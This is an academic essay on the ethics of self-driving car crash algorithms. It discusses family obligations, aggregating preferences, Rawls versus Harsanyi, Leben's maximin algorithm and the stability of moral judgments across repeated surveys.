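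Defenders of agent-relative obligations also need to deal with racism. Members of a white supremacist organisation may value their ties to each other very much, and someone who would save their own ethnic group first could call it loyalty. David Miller answers that special obligations arise only from relationships that are valuable in themselves and don't inherently involve injustice. That seems right, but it means we can't find out which ties count by asking people how strongly they feel them.

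Outsiders can also complain that they get less help only because they aren't related to the person who can give it. One reply, drawing on W. D. Ross, is that Ella owes her daughter more without owing anyone else less. This may work for time and money, because Ella can give strangers what she owes them and then do more for her daughter. It doesn't work in a crash, where her daughter may survive only if somebody else's child dies.

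Several philosophers have recently suggested that relationships intensify reasons that everyone already has. Everyone has the same reason to save Ella's daughter as to save any other child, but Ella's reason is stronger because she is the girl's mother. This explains how all children can be equally valuable even though parents ought to put their own first. It also makes the priority a matter of degree, which fits Parfit's remark that a parent shouldn't spare their child a bruise instead of saving a stranger's life.

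### Two parents and one ranking

Suppose a car with failed brakes will kill Ella's daughter if it stays on course and Farid's son if it swerves. If parents have special obligations to their children, Ella ought to make the car swerve if the choice is hers, and Farid ought to keep it on course if the choice is his. Both parents are then right, although they rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders.

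No single utility function can represent both rankings, because it would have to give swerving both a higher and a lower number than staying on course. Giving both outcomes the same number would misrepresent both parents, because it implies that neither has more reason to choose one outcome than the other.

Ella and Farid can agree on every fact and every moral principle, and each can even accept that the other ought to make the opposite choice. In an ordinary moral disagreement, such as when Ana counts a red light against pedestrians and another respondent doesn't, at least one person is mistaken, assuming there is a correct answer. Even if a large vote would cancel out mistakes of that kind, it doesn't help here, because neither parent is mistaken.

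### What averaging does to family ties

The Moral Machine avoided this problem by making every character a stranger. Suppose instead that a voting system recorded family ties and used the linear model from the previous section, in which the car acts on the average of everyone's weights. Each voter puts a weight of 1 on every death and an extra weight $w$ on the death of a relative. With $w = 10$, a voter would let ten strangers die to save one relative, and would be indifferent at eleven.

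If person $j$ has $k$ relatives among $N$ voters, then $k$ voters put a weight of $1 + w$ on $j$'s death and the other $N - k$ put a weight of 1 on it. The average is

$$\frac{k(1 + w) + (N - k)}{N} = 1 + \frac{wk}{N}$$

If Ella and Farid are the only voters and $w = 10$, each child's death gets a weight of 1 + 10/2 = 6. The two outcomes tie, so the result supports neither parent.

With 1.3 million voters, about as many as in the system built from Moral Machine answers, family ties barely change the average weight. If $j$ has five relatives among the voters, the average weight on $j$'s death is 1 + 50/1,300,000, or about 1.00004. For $j$ to count even twice as much as a person without relatives among the voters, $w$ would have to be 260,000, which means each voter would let a quarter of a million strangers die to save a cousin. But the small difference can still decide a case. When one of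 two otherwise similar people has to die, the car will spare the one with more relatives among the voters, even if the count is five to four.

In a small group, family ties can decide the result. Suppose the ten residents of a private estate vote on the program for its shuttle, and four of them are related to $j$. The average weight on $j$'s death is then 1 + 40/10 = 5, five times the weight on the death of someone without relatives among the voters. If the shuttle has to hit either $j$ or four such people, it will hit the four, because their deaths score −4 and $j$'s scores −5. The six voters unrelated to $j$ would all prefer that it hit $j$.

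The relatives claimed that they themselves ought to save $j$, which is compatible with other people having no special reason to do so. Neither result matches this. With 1.3 million voters, the claim has almost no effect on the system's decision, and with ten, it becomes a reason for everyone to favour $j$.

Researchers can pool people's views about special obligations if they attach the extra weight to a relationship rather than to a particular person. They could treat "the victim is the decider's relative" as a feature of the case, as Nagel does with his variable, and ask survey questions such as what a mother ought to do when her own child is in danger. If every voter put an extra weight of 10 on that feature, the average would also be 10, however many people voted. But the result would be a different ranking for each decider, and a manufacturer would still have to say who the decider is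 in a crash and whether the user's obligations apply to the car.

### Building family ties into the value of outcomes

Some philosophers accept that Ella and Farid should rank the outcomes differently, but deny that this is a problem for consequentialism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, James Dreier argues that any moral theory can be written as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, if what is best can vary from person to person. The outcome in which Ella's daughter lives is better relative to Ella, and the one in which Farid's son lives is better relative to Farid. A consequentialist can also include a constraint against killing, as an aim to minimise one's own killings, though the aim probably has to refer to the present moment too. Otherwise it would require Ella to kill one person today if that were the only way to avoid killing two next week.

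This can describe what each parent should do, but it makes pooling preferences harder. According to *Value and Agent-Relative Reasons*, the traditional view is that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. Harsanyi's theorem likewise assumes a single overall ranking. If what is best overall also varies from person to person, the theorem could at most give Ella one weighted sum and Farid another, and someone would still have to choose which one the car uses.

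Another option is to keep a single ranking but count parental care as one of the good things in it. Parfit's example is the aim that parents care for their own children. But everyone shares this aim, so Ella would have to neglect her daughter if that enabled two other parents to care for theirs, which someone who believes in special obligations could hardly accept.

### Impartial reasons for favouring one's own

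Many utilitarians think people usually do the most good by looking after those close to them. John Stuart Mill observed that few things hurt more than being let down by someone we relied on, and Henry Sidgwick worried that suppressing natural affection would leave people with little to counteract self-love. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, similarly argues that people should do what is likely to turn out well, which they can predict better for a small group they know than for distant strangers.

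Jackson's argument explains a lot about choosing birthday presents, since a mother knows better than a stranger what her daughter would enjoy. It explains very little about crashes, because a fast car is equally dangerous to her daughter and to a child she has never met. Michael Smith (2009), in *Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*, describes an everyday choice in which knowledge gives no advantage either. Bloggs can give $100 to his child or to a stranger, and he believes that the stranger would benefit slightly more and that nothing else depends on the choice. If Bloggs ought to favour his child anyway, Jackson's explanation is incomplete.

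Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, defends partiality as part of a good character. He describes a husband, John, who says he takes such good care of his wife because people should help when they are in a specially good position to do so. John's wife might well be hurt to hear this. Another husband, Juan, says he loves his wife and it means a lot to him to do things for her. Juan also believes that the world is better when people have relationships like theirs, and he would try to live differently if he thought his life was morally indefensible. Railton calls Juan a sophisticated consequentialist, someone who wants his life to have the best results he can achieve but doesn't calculate the results of everything he does.

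In one of Railton's examples, Linda is unhappy and Juan pays for an extra trip to visit her, though he knows that the money would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton accepts that Juan acts wrongly. He adds that Juan should probably keep the character that led him to do so, because a less devoted Juan might become cynical and do less good over his lifetime.

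This is consistent, but it treats much of family life as blameless wrongdoing. People who believe in special obligations think that visiting an unhappy wife can be the right thing to do. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton also misplaces the source of alienation. They think it comes partly from the conditions on which someone like Juan stays in a relationship, so giving him warmer motives doesn't remove it.

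Railton's argument seems to support an impartial car. People can't fine-tune their characters so that they are devoted to their families except when strangers need help more. But engineers can write an impartial program for crashes without making any parent love their child less.

In *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* (1988), Goodin argues that special duties, such as those to compatriots, are a way of dividing up the work of fulfilling general duties to everyone. People fulfil these general duties more effectively when each agent is responsible for particular people, just as a beach might assign each lifeguard a group of swimmers. On this view, a special duty has no moral force of its own, so general considerations can override it.

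If parents' duties work the same way, it is easy to see why someone else has to step in when a child's parents die, but harder to see what would be wrong with reassigning children. Suppose an agency could swap two toddlers between families without either child receiving worse care or anyone being unhappier in the long run. Most parents would still think they had a reason to refuse. The lifeguard comparison also doesn't fit a crash in which a single program decides between Ella's daughter and Farid's son. A lifeguard can concentrate on one group of swimmers because a colleague is watching the others, but no second program is protecting the child the first doesn't favour.

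These impartial accounts give sensible reasons for a lot of ordinary partiality. But they don't give Ella a reason to save her daughter when the usual benefits of partiality are absent, which can easily happen in a crash dilemma. We must then either accept special obligations as basic or explain away the very common conviction that she still has a reason.

### When every parent favours their own child

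Parfit's objection doesn't require anyone to care about total welfare. Suppose Ella and Farid are strangers who can't communicate. Each can save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm.

| | Farid helps his son | Farid helps Ella's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| **Ella helps her daughter** | Both children suffer the greater harm | The daughter is unharmed and the son suffers both harms |
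| **Ella helps Farid's son** | The daughter suffers both harms and the son is unharmed | Both children suffer the lesser harm |

Ella's daughter will be better off if Ella helps her, whatever Farid does, and the same goes for Farid and his son. But if both parents help their own child, both children end up worse off than if each parent had helped the other's. In Parfit's extreme version, each parent has four children in mortal danger and can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Two children live if both parents favour their own, and six live if neither does.

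Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, they all do worse at achieving the aims it gives them. Ella and Farid each aim to keep their own child safe, but her daughter and his son are both less safe when both parents act on such aims. This criticism judges the theory by the parents' own aims, so it does not assume consequentialism, though a defender of special obligations might protest that it does.

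A defender could also say that morality is a guide to what each person should do and was never meant to be judged by what happens when everyone follows it. Parfit replies that on most views of morality, including Kant's, it is a collective code for how we should all act. He also points out that ordinary morality comes close to his conclusion. If Ella and Farid could talk, the best thing Ella could do for her daughter would be to promise to help Farid's son on condition that Farid promised to help her daughter.

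Parfit's proposed revision applies only when favouring one's own makes things worse for everyone's own. In such cases, all should ideally stop. If some people won't, the rest should still stop as long as there are enough of them for their own children to gain. In one of his examples, poor fishermen feed their children from a shrinking stock of fish. Each fisherman's children eat slightly better if he catches all he can, but if every fisherman does this, all the children eat much worse. Each should therefore hold back if enough of the others do. Parfit makes an exception for some extreme cases. Parents who love their children may find it impossible to let one die to save three of a stranger's, and he thinks it is better on the whole that they keep this love, even though four more children die in his example.

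His argument suits car programs better than emergencies between strangers. Parents can agree on a program years before a crash, and none of them has to carry it out while watching their own child in danger. Suppose that programs favouring the child inside the car lead to 30 child deaths a year in a city, and impartial programs to 20. If every child spends about as much time in cars as on foot, the impartial program reduces each child's risk by a third, so every parent has a reason to support it for their own child's sake.

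But if Ella's daughter always travels by car and Farid's son always walks, the daughter may be safer with the program that favours passengers. Parfit's argument then gives Ella no reason to give up that program, because the argument applies only when *everyone's* special aims are achieved less well. He also considers a simpler theory, on which each person should promote all parents' special aims equally. He finds this theory more appealing in theoretical terms, but acknowledges that his argument for the limited revision doesn't establish it, because some people would achieve their own aims less well. Parents who are partial to their own children can therefore agree on an impartial program if their children face similar risks, or if they don't yet know which children will be in the cars and which on the crossing.

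## The case for choosing behind a veil of ignorance

A veil of ignorance turns the parents' uncertainty about where their children will be into a general method for choosing rules. Someone behind the veil knows how each rule would affect everyone, but not which person they are.

If everyone behind the veil of ignorance has the same information and wants to do well, a choice that is reasonable for one person is reasonable for all of them, so they don't need to vote. The hard part is deciding how much they should know and how they should choose when uncertain. The two classic answers date from the 1950s and recommend different actions in some crashes.

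### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines a man who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it and would be a minor official under socialism. That is only a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, the man must choose as if he had the same chance of taking anyone's place in either society. If there are $n$ people, his expected utility is

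$$\frac{1}{n}u_1 + \frac{1}{n}u_2 + \dots + \frac{1}{n}u_n$$

which is simply the average utility. A chooser who maximises expected utility therefore picks whichever society has the higher average. If both societies have the same number of people, it also has the higher total. This gives Harsanyi a second route to utilitarianism, and it supplies the equal weights that his aggregation theorem leaves open.

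The chooser has to imagine having the other person's tastes as well as their circumstances. For example, whether a dormitory's fish-heavy menu is fair depends on the students' taste for fish, not the judge's. Harsanyi thinks it makes sense to compare different people's satisfaction in this way because the same psychological laws apply to everyone. If I had your biology and life history, I would have your preferences. He admits that we often know too little to make these comparisons accurately.

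In the crash with two pedestrians and one passenger, a chooser behind the veil has a two-in-three chance of being a pedestrian, so the car should swerve. Ana's objection to pedestrians who cross on red no longer counts, unless a rule against them would make the streets safer. Social status is harder to exclude, because a chooser who thinks an executive's remaining years would be happier than a homeless person's has some reason to save the executive.

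### The separateness of persons

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) objects that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." It makes sense to put up with an hour at the dentist for healthy teeth, because the person who suffers also gets the benefit. Rawls thinks utilitarians reason about society in the same way, as if everyone's gains and losses belonged to one life. But if a society enslaves one person to make a thousand others slightly richer, the slave gets none of the benefit.

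Harsanyi's chooser considers each life in turn but still makes this mistake, because the chooser treats those lives as prizes in a single lottery. Someone behind the veil might accept a small risk of slavery for a large chance of extra wealth, but the person who becomes a slave never gets the wealth. Rawls adds that the chooser judges each position by the tastes of whoever occupies it, so the average doesn't measure how well a society would serve any one person's aims.

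This objection has force against slavery, but its implications for crashes are less clear. The passenger and the two pedestrians are all separate people, so if the pedestrians' survival can't compensate the passenger for dying, the passenger's survival can't compensate either pedestrian for dying. The separateness of persons may rule out some justifications for the car's choice, but it doesn't determine whom the car should save.

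### Why Rawls protects the worst off

Rawls calls his version of the choice the original position. The people in it know nothing about their personal characteristics or their social and historical circumstances, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*. Rawls also gives them no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any particular position. But they know general facts about psychology and economics, and they want "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful whatever else a person wants.

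Rawls argues that these people would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone and then fair equality of opportunity. They would allow inequalities of wealth only when these benefit the worst-off group, a condition he calls the difference principle. For example, surgeons may earn more than cleaners if the higher pay attracts enough good surgeons that cleaners end up better off than under equal pay.

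The difference principle resembles maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. Rawls thinks maximin is reasonable when the chooser can't estimate the probabilities, cares little about getting more than the minimum it guarantees, and might suffer something intolerable under the other options. He believes the original position comes close to meeting all three conditions. His principles guarantee everyone a decent life with secure liberties, while a utilitarian society might persecute a minority.

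A second reason is that the parties must choose principles they can honestly expect to keep, whoever they turn out to be. In a utilitarian society, the poor may have to accept worse prospects for their whole lives so that richer people can have more. Rawls doubts that people could accept this willingly, a difficulty he calls the strains of commitment.

This argument doesn't depend on a pessimistic attitude to risk. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) says that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things". Daskal (2015) notes in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* that Rawls later acknowledged that his argument doesn't need the rule for choosing under uncertainty.

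### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi argues against maximin with an everyday example. You live in New York and must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that you would have to fly to. The worst possible outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so under maximin you must stay in New York, however safe the plane is and however much you want the other job. Someone who followed maximin consistently could never cross a street either, because a car might hit them.

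Harsanyi also thinks people can't avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose, for free, between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever bet you choose, you act as if you thought that result at least 50% likely. In the same way, people who follow maximin act as if the worst outcome were almost certain, and he sees no justification for assuming that.

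His moral counterexamples are more troubling. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle favours the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the drug would do far more good for the first.

Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle". He meant the veil for choosing the basic structure of society, including its constitution, its economic system and the family, so doctors don't have to use it to decide whom to treat. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". A health service can face the doctor's choice on behalf of hundreds of thousands of patients, and he asked at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change.

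Harsanyi is right that a number can't make this difference, but Rawls's distinction needn't depend on numbers. The basic structure shapes people's prospects from birth, and they can hardly opt out of it. A crash program might run in ten million cars without having that kind of influence. Rawls's arguments about liberty and lifelong poverty therefore don't show that a car should use maximin.

Daskal traces the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi to continuity, one of the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem. If even the tiniest chance of losing one's basic liberties outweighed everything else, a person behind the veil could refuse Harsanyi's gamble even if they knew the odds. Daskal thinks rejecting continuity is Rawls's most natural reply, but concludes that it might at best support part of the principle of equal liberties, and not the difference principle. Rejecting continuity seems even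 harder to justify for crashes, because people accept tiny risks of death for trivial benefits every day, such as when they cross a road to buy milk.

Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the two versions express different moral ideals, and that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi made a technical error. Rawls's version represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal point of view. This seems right about whether the chooser should have probabilities, but it doesn't justify maximin when the chooser has them.

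### Family ties behind the veil

In 1971 Rawls described the parties as heads of families who care about their descendants. He needed an assumption like this to explain why one generation should save for the next. Harsanyi points out that under the difference principle alone, a generation should save nothing, because later generations will probably be richer anyway. He complains that Rawls makes the parties selfish in every other respect and adds concern for descendants only to avoid that result.

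Rawls's parties know that they care about some people in the next generation, but not who those people are. Behind the veil, Ella may know that she has a child whom she would give almost anything to save. She doesn't know whether the child is in the car or on the crossing, so her love gives her a reason to make both places safer but no reason to favour either.

Harsanyi counts favouring one's family as a personal preference, which people set aside when they judge morally. But family ties still affect his calculation. A chooser who might turn out to be Ella or Farid has to count the grief Ella would feel if her daughter died and the grief Farid would feel if his son died. Other things being equal, the car should therefore spare the child whom more people would mourn, much as averaging relatives' votes favours the person with the larger family. Neither method gives Ella a reason of her own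 to save her daughter, although people behind the veil might choose a rule that lets parents favour their children.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin criticised Rawls's treatment of the family in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). Rawls included the family in the basic structure but largely assumed that families were just. If each party speaks for a household, nobody has a reason to ask whether the household treats its own members fairly. For example, a wife may do most of the unpaid work and be unable to support herself if the marriage ends. Okin wanted to keep the veil and have it hide each person's sex, so that the parties would care how husbands and wives divide work and money.

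Her criticism also applies to a car with a family inside. A father who bought the car might want it to protect his children even if that puts him in more danger, while his wife might want it to protect the whole family equally. Treating "the passengers" as having a single interest hides this disagreement.

### A maximin algorithm for cars

The philosopher Derek Leben applied the veil to crash dilemmas in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action it could take. It then finds the lowest chance under each action and picks the action whose lowest chance is highest. If two actions tie, it compares the next-lowest chances, and if it can't break the tie, it chooses at random.

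Leben's later book, *Ethics for Robots* (2019), describes where the estimates could come from. The car would track how fast and at what angle it is approaching each person, and whether that person is on foot, on a bicycle or inside a vehicle. It could also use age and body size, because they affect how likely someone is to survive an impact. But it would ignore race, religion and occupation, which someone behind the veil wouldn't know about themselves. Leben therefore thinks the Moral Machine's questions about homeless people and executives measure discriminatory biases and should not be used to program a car.

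Suppose a car has one passenger and there are three pedestrians ahead. The car can swerve into a barrier (option A) or brake in a straight line (option B), with these chances of survival:

| | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest chance | Average chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| **Option B** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 2.5 |

A chooser following maximin picks option B, because the person worst off has a 0.2 chance of surviving instead of 0.1. Harsanyi's chooser has a one-in-four chance of being the passenger and a three-in-four chance of being a pedestrian. The chooser's overall chance of survival is ¼ × 0.1 + ¾ × 0.9 = 0.7 under option A and ¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.2 = 0.375 under option B, so option A is better under the equal-chance rule. Option A also has fewer expected deaths, with 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.2 compared with 0.1 + 3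 × 0.8 = 2.5 under option B.

Both methods use the same survival estimates and favor nobody. They differ over whether the chooser may use the number of people in each position to work out the probability of being in it. Without those numbers, the chooser knows only that option A gives people a survival chance of 0.1 or 0.9, and option B gives them 0.2 or 0.9. Option B then looks better even to someone who enjoys taking risks. That changes once the chooser knows that three of the four people have the 0.9 chance under option A and only one has it under option B.

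The number of pedestrians also makes no difference under maximin. With 300 pedestrians, maximin still requires option B, although expected deaths are then about 240 instead of 31.

### Should the chooser know how many people there are?

Leben accepts Harsanyi's claim that a self-interested person behind the veil should maximise expected value, but replies that Rawls's veil is "thick", meaning it hides how many people are in each position, so the chooser has no probabilities to use. He defends the thick veil on the grounds that everyone's interests should be identical behind it. A chooser who knows that one person in 50 is paralysed can treat paralysis as a 2% risk, but one who knows only that somebody is paralysed has to take that person's situation as seriously as anyone's.

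But Harsanyi's veil already makes everyone's interests identical. All four people in the example would have the same one-in-four chance of being the passenger, so none of them could gain by favouring a particular position. Hiding the numbers doesn't make the choice more impartial, and it leaves out the fact that three people are in danger on the road. The car would need to detect all three anyway to estimate their chances of survival.

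Leben also defends maximin by its results. He thinks morality evolved to help self-interested creatures cooperate, and he argues that maximin leads to cooperation in games where maximizing the total payoff sometimes doesn't. Even if he is right, everyone in those games can gain by cooperating. In a crash dilemma, an action that helps the passenger harms the pedestrians, so maximin's success at producing cooperation is weak evidence about what the car should do.

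Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that Leben's choice differs importantly from Rawls's. Survival is plausibly a primary good, since people need it for anything else they want, but a *chance* of survival is less obviously one. The people behind Leben's veil are therefore choosing between gambles. Rawls's conditions for using maximin don't seem to hold here either. Option B guarantees at least a 0.2 chance of survival, but people would hardly be content with that minimum and would care a lot about getting 0.9 instead.

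Keeling also relies on the Archimedean property, which is closely related to continuity. Maximin violates it because it rules out even a tiny chance of the worst position, whatever the other positions offer. Suppose one action gives 999 people a 0.99 chance of survival and one person a 0.10 chance, while another gives all 1,000 people a 0.11 chance. Maximin selects the second action, with about 890 expected deaths instead of 11. A person behind the veil would make the same choice only if they were extraordinarily afraid of being that one person.

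John Danaher's blog post *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) summarises Leben's two answers to such worries. The first is that maximin may look more attractive to people who really imagine not knowing who they are. The second is that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The second answer is probably true, but it applies equally to every rule, so it gives no reason to accept maximin's results.

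In his book, Leben changed how the algorithm handles ties. His original method ignored everyone whose chance of survival tied for lowest. If the car had to kill either one person or five, and all six would otherwise be unharmed, it would toss a coin. The new method, leximin, removes only one tied person from each option at a time. After one death is removed from each option, four remain in one and none in the other, so the car saves the five. Keeling points out that philosophers and economists already knew about leximin and its preference for saving the greater number.

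The change makes little difference in realistic crashes, because estimated chances of survival will almost never be exactly equal. In Danaher's example, the car hits four pedestrians, who each have a 0.05 chance of survival, because its passenger would have only a 0.01 chance if it swerved. If the two figures were swapped, it would swerve. An error of a few percentage points in the estimates could therefore determine whether one person or four people probably die.

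An intermediate rule would give the worst-placed person extra weight but not absolute priority. IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles* describes driving software from the Technical University of Munich that is designed both to minimise total risk and to protect those whom a collision might harm most. Suppose a program scores each action by its average chance of survival plus $k$ times its lowest chance. In the passenger example, option A scores 0.7 + 0.1$k$ and option B scores 0.375 + 0.2$k$, so option B scores higher only if $k$ is above 3.25. The veil doesn't determine $k$, so someone still has to choose it.

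Another objection applies to both classic versions. Hübner and White, in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018), argue that people already involved in an impending crash differ morally from people who aren't. Suppose the car could save two pedestrians in its path by mounting the pavement and killing a man at a bus stop. Behind the veil, the man's position is one of three, and under the equal-chance rule the car should hit him. Many people think he has a stronger claim to be left alone, because the danger wasn't heading towards him. A defender of the veil can reply that this claim needs a justification the man would accept without knowing he was the one at the bus stop.

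### Choosing a program before anyone crashes

Leben applies maximin to each crash separately, but a manufacturer chooses a program that will run in many cars for years. Someone behind the veil could instead ask how much risk each program would impose on them over a year, before anyone knows who will be in a crash.

Suppose a city has a million people who always travel by car, a million who always walk, and 100 crashes a year like the one in the example. A program that always chooses option A would kill about 90 riders and 30 walkers a year. A program that always chooses option B would kill about 10 riders and 240 walkers. Riders face the greatest risk under the first program, at 90 in a million a year, and walkers under the second, at 240 in a million. Under maximin, option A is now the better choice, as it is under the equal-chance rule.

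The maximin choice changes because each crash endangers three pedestrians, which raises every walker's yearly risk. This result depends on the relative size of the two groups. With more than about 2.7 walkers per rider, each walker's share of the risk would be small enough to make option B the maximin choice again. If everyone rode and walked equally often, the maximin choice would always be the program that kills fewer people.

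## Are moral preferences fixed?

A car can stay on the road for fifteen years, and a program based on a survey keeps using the answers people gave at the start. The simplest way to check whether they would still give those answers is to ask them again. Researchers have mostly done this with questions about who should receive a donated kidney. A few studies use trolley problems, which are more like car crashes.

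### Asking the same question again

Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks, varying only the order of presentation. On average, people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10–18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

These studies had fewer than 50 participants each, so *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed a larger group. It analysed 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, held about two days apart. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should get a transplant. Eight facts described each patient, including how many years of life the transplant would add and how many violent crimes the patient had committed. Six of the comparisons appeared twice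 in every session, with the facts and patients reshuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

In the easiest of these six, seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. In the hardest, four facts favoured each patient. One had waited longer, would work more hours, had a healthier weight and no criminal record. The other had more dependent children, would gain 15 years of life instead of 10, drank less and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

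The researchers found each person's most common answer to a repeated comparison and counted how often the person gave a different one. On average, people did so 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the comparison was hard. Two answers from the same person conflict more often than this. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time at random, any two of their answers will differ 32% of the time, because either one could be the exception (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

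Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found similar instability in trolley problems. They asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six cases in which someone could cause one death to save five people. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and rated the same cases again about a week later. On average, 14% of the ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other, and 54% of participants reversed at least one judgment. Since the average reversal was 3.6 points, few of these people can have been near the middle of the scale.

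Judgments about crashes are probably not much steadier, since many crash dilemmas also involve killing one person to save several. But we can't assume the exact rates are the same for cars. Most people find it easy to choose between killing two pedestrians and killing one, but choosing between two elderly doctors and a jaywalking teenager may be as hard as the hardest kidney case. The kidney studies also involve withholding a scarce treatment, while a car that swerves kills someone who would otherwise have been safe. And none of these studies lasted much longer than two weeks, so we can learn very little from them about how people's views change over the lifetime of a car.

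### Changing one's mind and making mistakes

Suppose Gita counts past crimes heavily against kidney patients in the first session and ignores them by the fifth. She may have thought about it and decided that a criminal record shouldn't stop anyone from getting a kidney. Or she may be tired and have stopped reading the line about crimes. Keswani and colleagues call the first kind of change legitimate and think an AI system should follow it, but they think the system should ignore changes caused by fatigue, inattention or other morally arbitrary factors. So researchers should use her latest answers if she has reflected and her earliest if she is tired, and in neither case should they average all her answers.

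About half of the participants gradually relied more on the factors they considered most important. They could have been saving effort or working out what they really cared about. Both explanations predict the same choices, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changing answers aren't just random, because people were less consistent when a comparison was difficult or when they weighed many factors. This is weak evidence, since noise also makes close decisions flip more often, even if nobody changes their mind. In the voting system built from Moral Machine answers, for example, every voter's preferences are fixed, but a voter still has a 20% chance of picking the lower-scoring outcome when the scores differ by 0.84, and a 6% chance when they differ by 1.55.

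The way people's decisions drifted over time is better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was only −0.12. Steady noise would also make the models disagree, but by the same amount after a week as after two days. The researchers also trained a program on one session and tested it on later ones. For the 153 people who were below the median for consistency in both their answers and their models, its predictions got worse over time in three of four tests. This suggests that some people's preferences, or at least their ways of answering, were shifting.

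The models also made more errors overall when predicting the answers of these 153 people than those of the 147 who were consistent on both measures. The gap was 16 percentage points for a model trained on each person separately and 5 for a language model trained on everyone's answers together. The higher error rate alone doesn't show why the 153 were inconsistent, because reflecting and guessing could both make their answers hard to predict.

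To find out why people had changed their judgments, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third session and asked whether they had changed their minds after thinking about the cases or discussing them. Those who said yes accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions. Most changes also didn't last. People who had reversed a judgment once were more likely to reverse it again, whereas someone who has found a good reason to change their mind would usually keep the new view. People's reports about their own thinking are unreliable, but these findings suggest that most of the variation from week to week is noise. This may not be true over decades, in which whole societies have changed their views on matters such as divorce and homosexuality.

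Mistaking change for noise can also make the survey less effective. To save time, researchers sometimes use a person's earlier answers to choose the most informative next question, a method called active learning. In simulations published in 2024, Keswani and colleagues found that this worked no better than asking random questions, and sometimes worse, when the simulated person's preferences changed drastically and there were many features to consider. The method still relied on the old answers. One version worked well when noise mostly affected close decisions.

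The obvious remedy is to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) does this for self-driving cars, in a qualitative study of the ethical principles behind experts' decisions to change or keep their opinions in trolley problems. Running such a study with a million people is much harder than recording their clicks on a website.

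### Does noise cancel out in a large sample?

A defender of pooling can reply that individual inconsistency doesn't matter, because random errors in one direction offset random errors in the other. This is true if everyone is equally inconsistent. Suppose 55% of people favour option A, 45% favour option B, and everyone gives the wrong answer with probability $f$. A's recorded lead is then

$$(0.55 - 0.45)(1 - 2f)$$

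With a flip rate of $f$ = 0.2, A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 6. A still wins at any flip rate below one half.

The argument fails if the two sides flip at different rates. Suppose people who favour A flip 20% of the time and people who favour B flip 6% of the time:

| | Share of people | Recorded answers for A | Recorded answers for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Favour A** | 55% | 44% | 11% |
| **Favour B** | 45% | 2.7% | 42.3% |
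| **Total** | 100% | 46.7% | 53.3% |

B wins although most people favour A, and a larger sample doesn't help. With 1.3 million respondents, A's recorded share would almost certainly be within 0.2 points of 46.7%, which is still less than half. If B's supporters flip 6% of the time, B wins whenever A's supporters flip more than 14% of the time.

The example is hypothetical, because the 6% and 20% in the kidney study come from different comparisons, not from opposite sides of the same one. But such a gap could easily arise, for instance if A's supporters found the choice difficult and B's supporters found it obvious. Even a majority vote would then give more influence to people with firmer views, much as averaging utilities does.

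Economists have studied the same problem with money. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding out whether people prefer a safe option to a riskier gamble, which are asking them to choose and inferring their preference from the values they put on the options. The two methods often give different group totals, which many researchers took as evidence that people have no stable preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that stable preferences can produce such differences, and even majorities for opposite options, if noise affects the two methods differently. Under their strongest assumptions about noise, only 20% of 323 earlier experiments were statistically incompatible with stable preferences.

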